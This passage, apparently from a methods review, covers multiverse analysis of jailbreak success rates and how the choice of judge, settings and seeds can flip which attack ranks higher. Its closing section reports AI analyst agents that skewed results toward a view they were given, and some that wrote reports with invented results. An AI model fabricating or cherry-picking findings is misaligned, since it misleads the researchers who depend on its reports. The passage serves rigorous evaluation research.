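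Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, distinguish two ways of reading a multiverse analysis. Some researchers treat the spread of estimates as the finding, while others always read an estimate together with the choices that produced it. As an example of the first, they cite Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who concluded in 2025 from 3.6 billion specifications that results in political science are not robust. Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were unjustified, and the estimates became more stable once most of those were removed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied by emphasising that their method shows which decisions matter, a position closer to the second reading.

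The second reading is the useful one for jailbreak results, but it requires looking at combinations of choices. A common analysis fits a regression that gives each option a single average effect. Across all eight attacks, Nguyen and colleagues' mean ASR was 68.3% under the keyword rule and 26.8% under the language-model judge, so the regression would estimate that the keyword rule adds about 41 points. For persuasion it adds only 9, and for translation it adds 93. This difference reverses the ranking of the two attacks, but the average effect hides it. Linde and colleagues instead propose drawing a decision tree and pruning it to the most influential choices. The tree would need only one split, between the language-model judge and the other two scoring methods, to predict every time whether persuasion or translation has the higher ASR.

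Maple and colleagues have already varied an attack's settings in this way, and the review *What Counts as Attack Success?* varied the judge. A fuller multiverse analysis would vary the attack's settings, the judge and the random seed together.

### A practical design

The number of combinations grows quickly, but scoring a response again takes much less work than repeating an attack. Researchers should therefore save every response and score the same set with every judge. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also keeping the prompts in order, the decisions that ended a search, failed calls and retries, and any judge output that the software couldn't parse. With this record, a later team can apply a new judge or cutoff without attacking the model again. The team can't recover responses that an attack never generated because an earlier judge's output ended it.

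Researchers should fully cross the few choices that matter most, testing every combination of their options, and can draw a random sample from the rest. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends a selective "mini-multiverse" when the analysis requires a lot of computation, and advises preregistering the selection because researchers could manipulate it. It also recommends reporting combinations that crash or fail to produce a result, which published papers usually omit.

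A study of persuasion and translation attacks could test both on each of three target models and score the responses with each of three judges that all measure useful help. It might use 240 distinct requests and five responses per request, so one run of both attacks on all three models would produce 7,200 responses. Four technical settings, such as the wording of the attack's instructions, with three defensible options each would give 81 configurations. The team could draw 12 of these at random and run each with two seeds.

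| | All 81 configurations | 12 sampled configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, with two seeds each | 162 | 24 |
| Target-model responses | 1,166,400 | 172,800 |
| Verdicts from three judges | 3,499,200 | 518,400 |
| Total calls | 4,665,600 | 691,200 |

At an assumed average of $0.001 per call, the sampled grid would cost about $700 and the full grid about $4,700. Writing new persuasive prompts for each of the 24 runs would add 28,800 calls if the three target models shared the prompts. The translation attack also needs translations in both directions. An attack that needs as much computation as GCG would make even the sampled grid expensive.

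The judges also need to be checked against human labels. Labelling 100 responses for each pair of attack and model, 600 in total, would cost about $1,100 at the rate Souly and colleagues paid. All three judges score the same responses, so one set of labels is enough.

Sampling only 12 of the 81 configurations risks missing those that reverse the ranking. If 16 configurations reversed it, a random sample of 12 would include at least one of them about 94% of the time. If only one did, the chance of including it would be 15%. A sample of 12 can therefore show whether a ranking usually holds across settings, but it can't be relied on to find a rare reversal.

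To divide the variation among its sources, researchers can fit a multilevel logistic regression to the labels. In simplified form,

log-odds of success = attack + judge + (attack × judge) + prompt + seed + configuration.

The model estimates separate variances for prompts, seeds and configurations. The judges should have individual effects instead of a shared variance, because three judges are too few to estimate a variance and were not chosen at random. The model also needs a term for each response. Without it, three verdicts on the same response would count as three independent results.

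The interactions matter most when comparing attacks. A strict judge or a hard prompt does not change the ranking if it lowers both attacks' log-odds equally. The full model should therefore let the effects of prompts, seeds and configurations differ between attacks, as it already does for judges. Researchers should fit separate models for one-shot and best-of-K success.

### Multiverses run by AI agents

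AI agents can now carry out much of this work. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report, at a cost of about $1.68. The agents' instructions differed only in a short paragraph that gave them a view for or against immigration.

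The average gap between the two groups' reported effects was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human teams with opposing views in an earlier study. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real effect, a gap of 0.008 remained. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts approved 78% of a sample of 40 reports. Readers who saw only one such report would have little reason to suspect selection.

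Miao and colleagues also built a multiverse from the agents' logs. They added agents with no stated view, pooled everything the agents had tried, and kept the 4,392 specifications that passed review, at a total cost of about $100. The results ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive, and the choice of immigration measure affected them most. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative effects, while those that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. The two measures arguably correspond to different estimands, the same problem Auspurg raised about the 3.6 billion specifications.

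Miao and colleagues use the pooled results to calculate an m-value, the probability that a randomly drawn analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. A p-value, by contrast, is based on hypothetical new data with the analysis held fixed. Of the analyses that human teams had reported on this question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been drawn at random.

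An m-value measures how unusual a result is, not whether it is wrong. If most agents scored jailbreaks with a keyword rule, a study with a carefully validated judge could get a very low m-value because its scoring was more accurate. The m-value also depends on which agents are used for comparison, although a second set of agents built with a different company's model agreed on 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 threshold.

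Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a similar experiment with 4,946 analyses of three datasets. They fixed the estimand in advance, so all their agents were estimating the same quantity. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told that it was implausible and agents encouraged to search for support. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief was enough to make their agents' results differ, perhaps because each agent had 100 results to choose from.

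Agents also make mistakes that can be hard to see in a long list of results. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents wrote confident reports with invented results, and others recalled a published finding instead of analysing the data. An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected a third of the main runs, including 57% of the runs by agents most strongly encouraged to find support. Auditing therefore removed many of the worst analyses, but the differences between the groups remained among the runs that passed.

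Given a set of saved jailbreak responses, an agent could try hundreds of judge instructions, cutoffs and exclusion rules, including some the researchers had not considered. It could as easily search for the one combination in which a new attack wins. Bertran and colleagues propose that authors who use AI analysts publish the analysts' prompts and report the full range of results. Jailbreak researchers would also have to publish the agent's complete log, because the prompts alone do not show how many combinations it tried.
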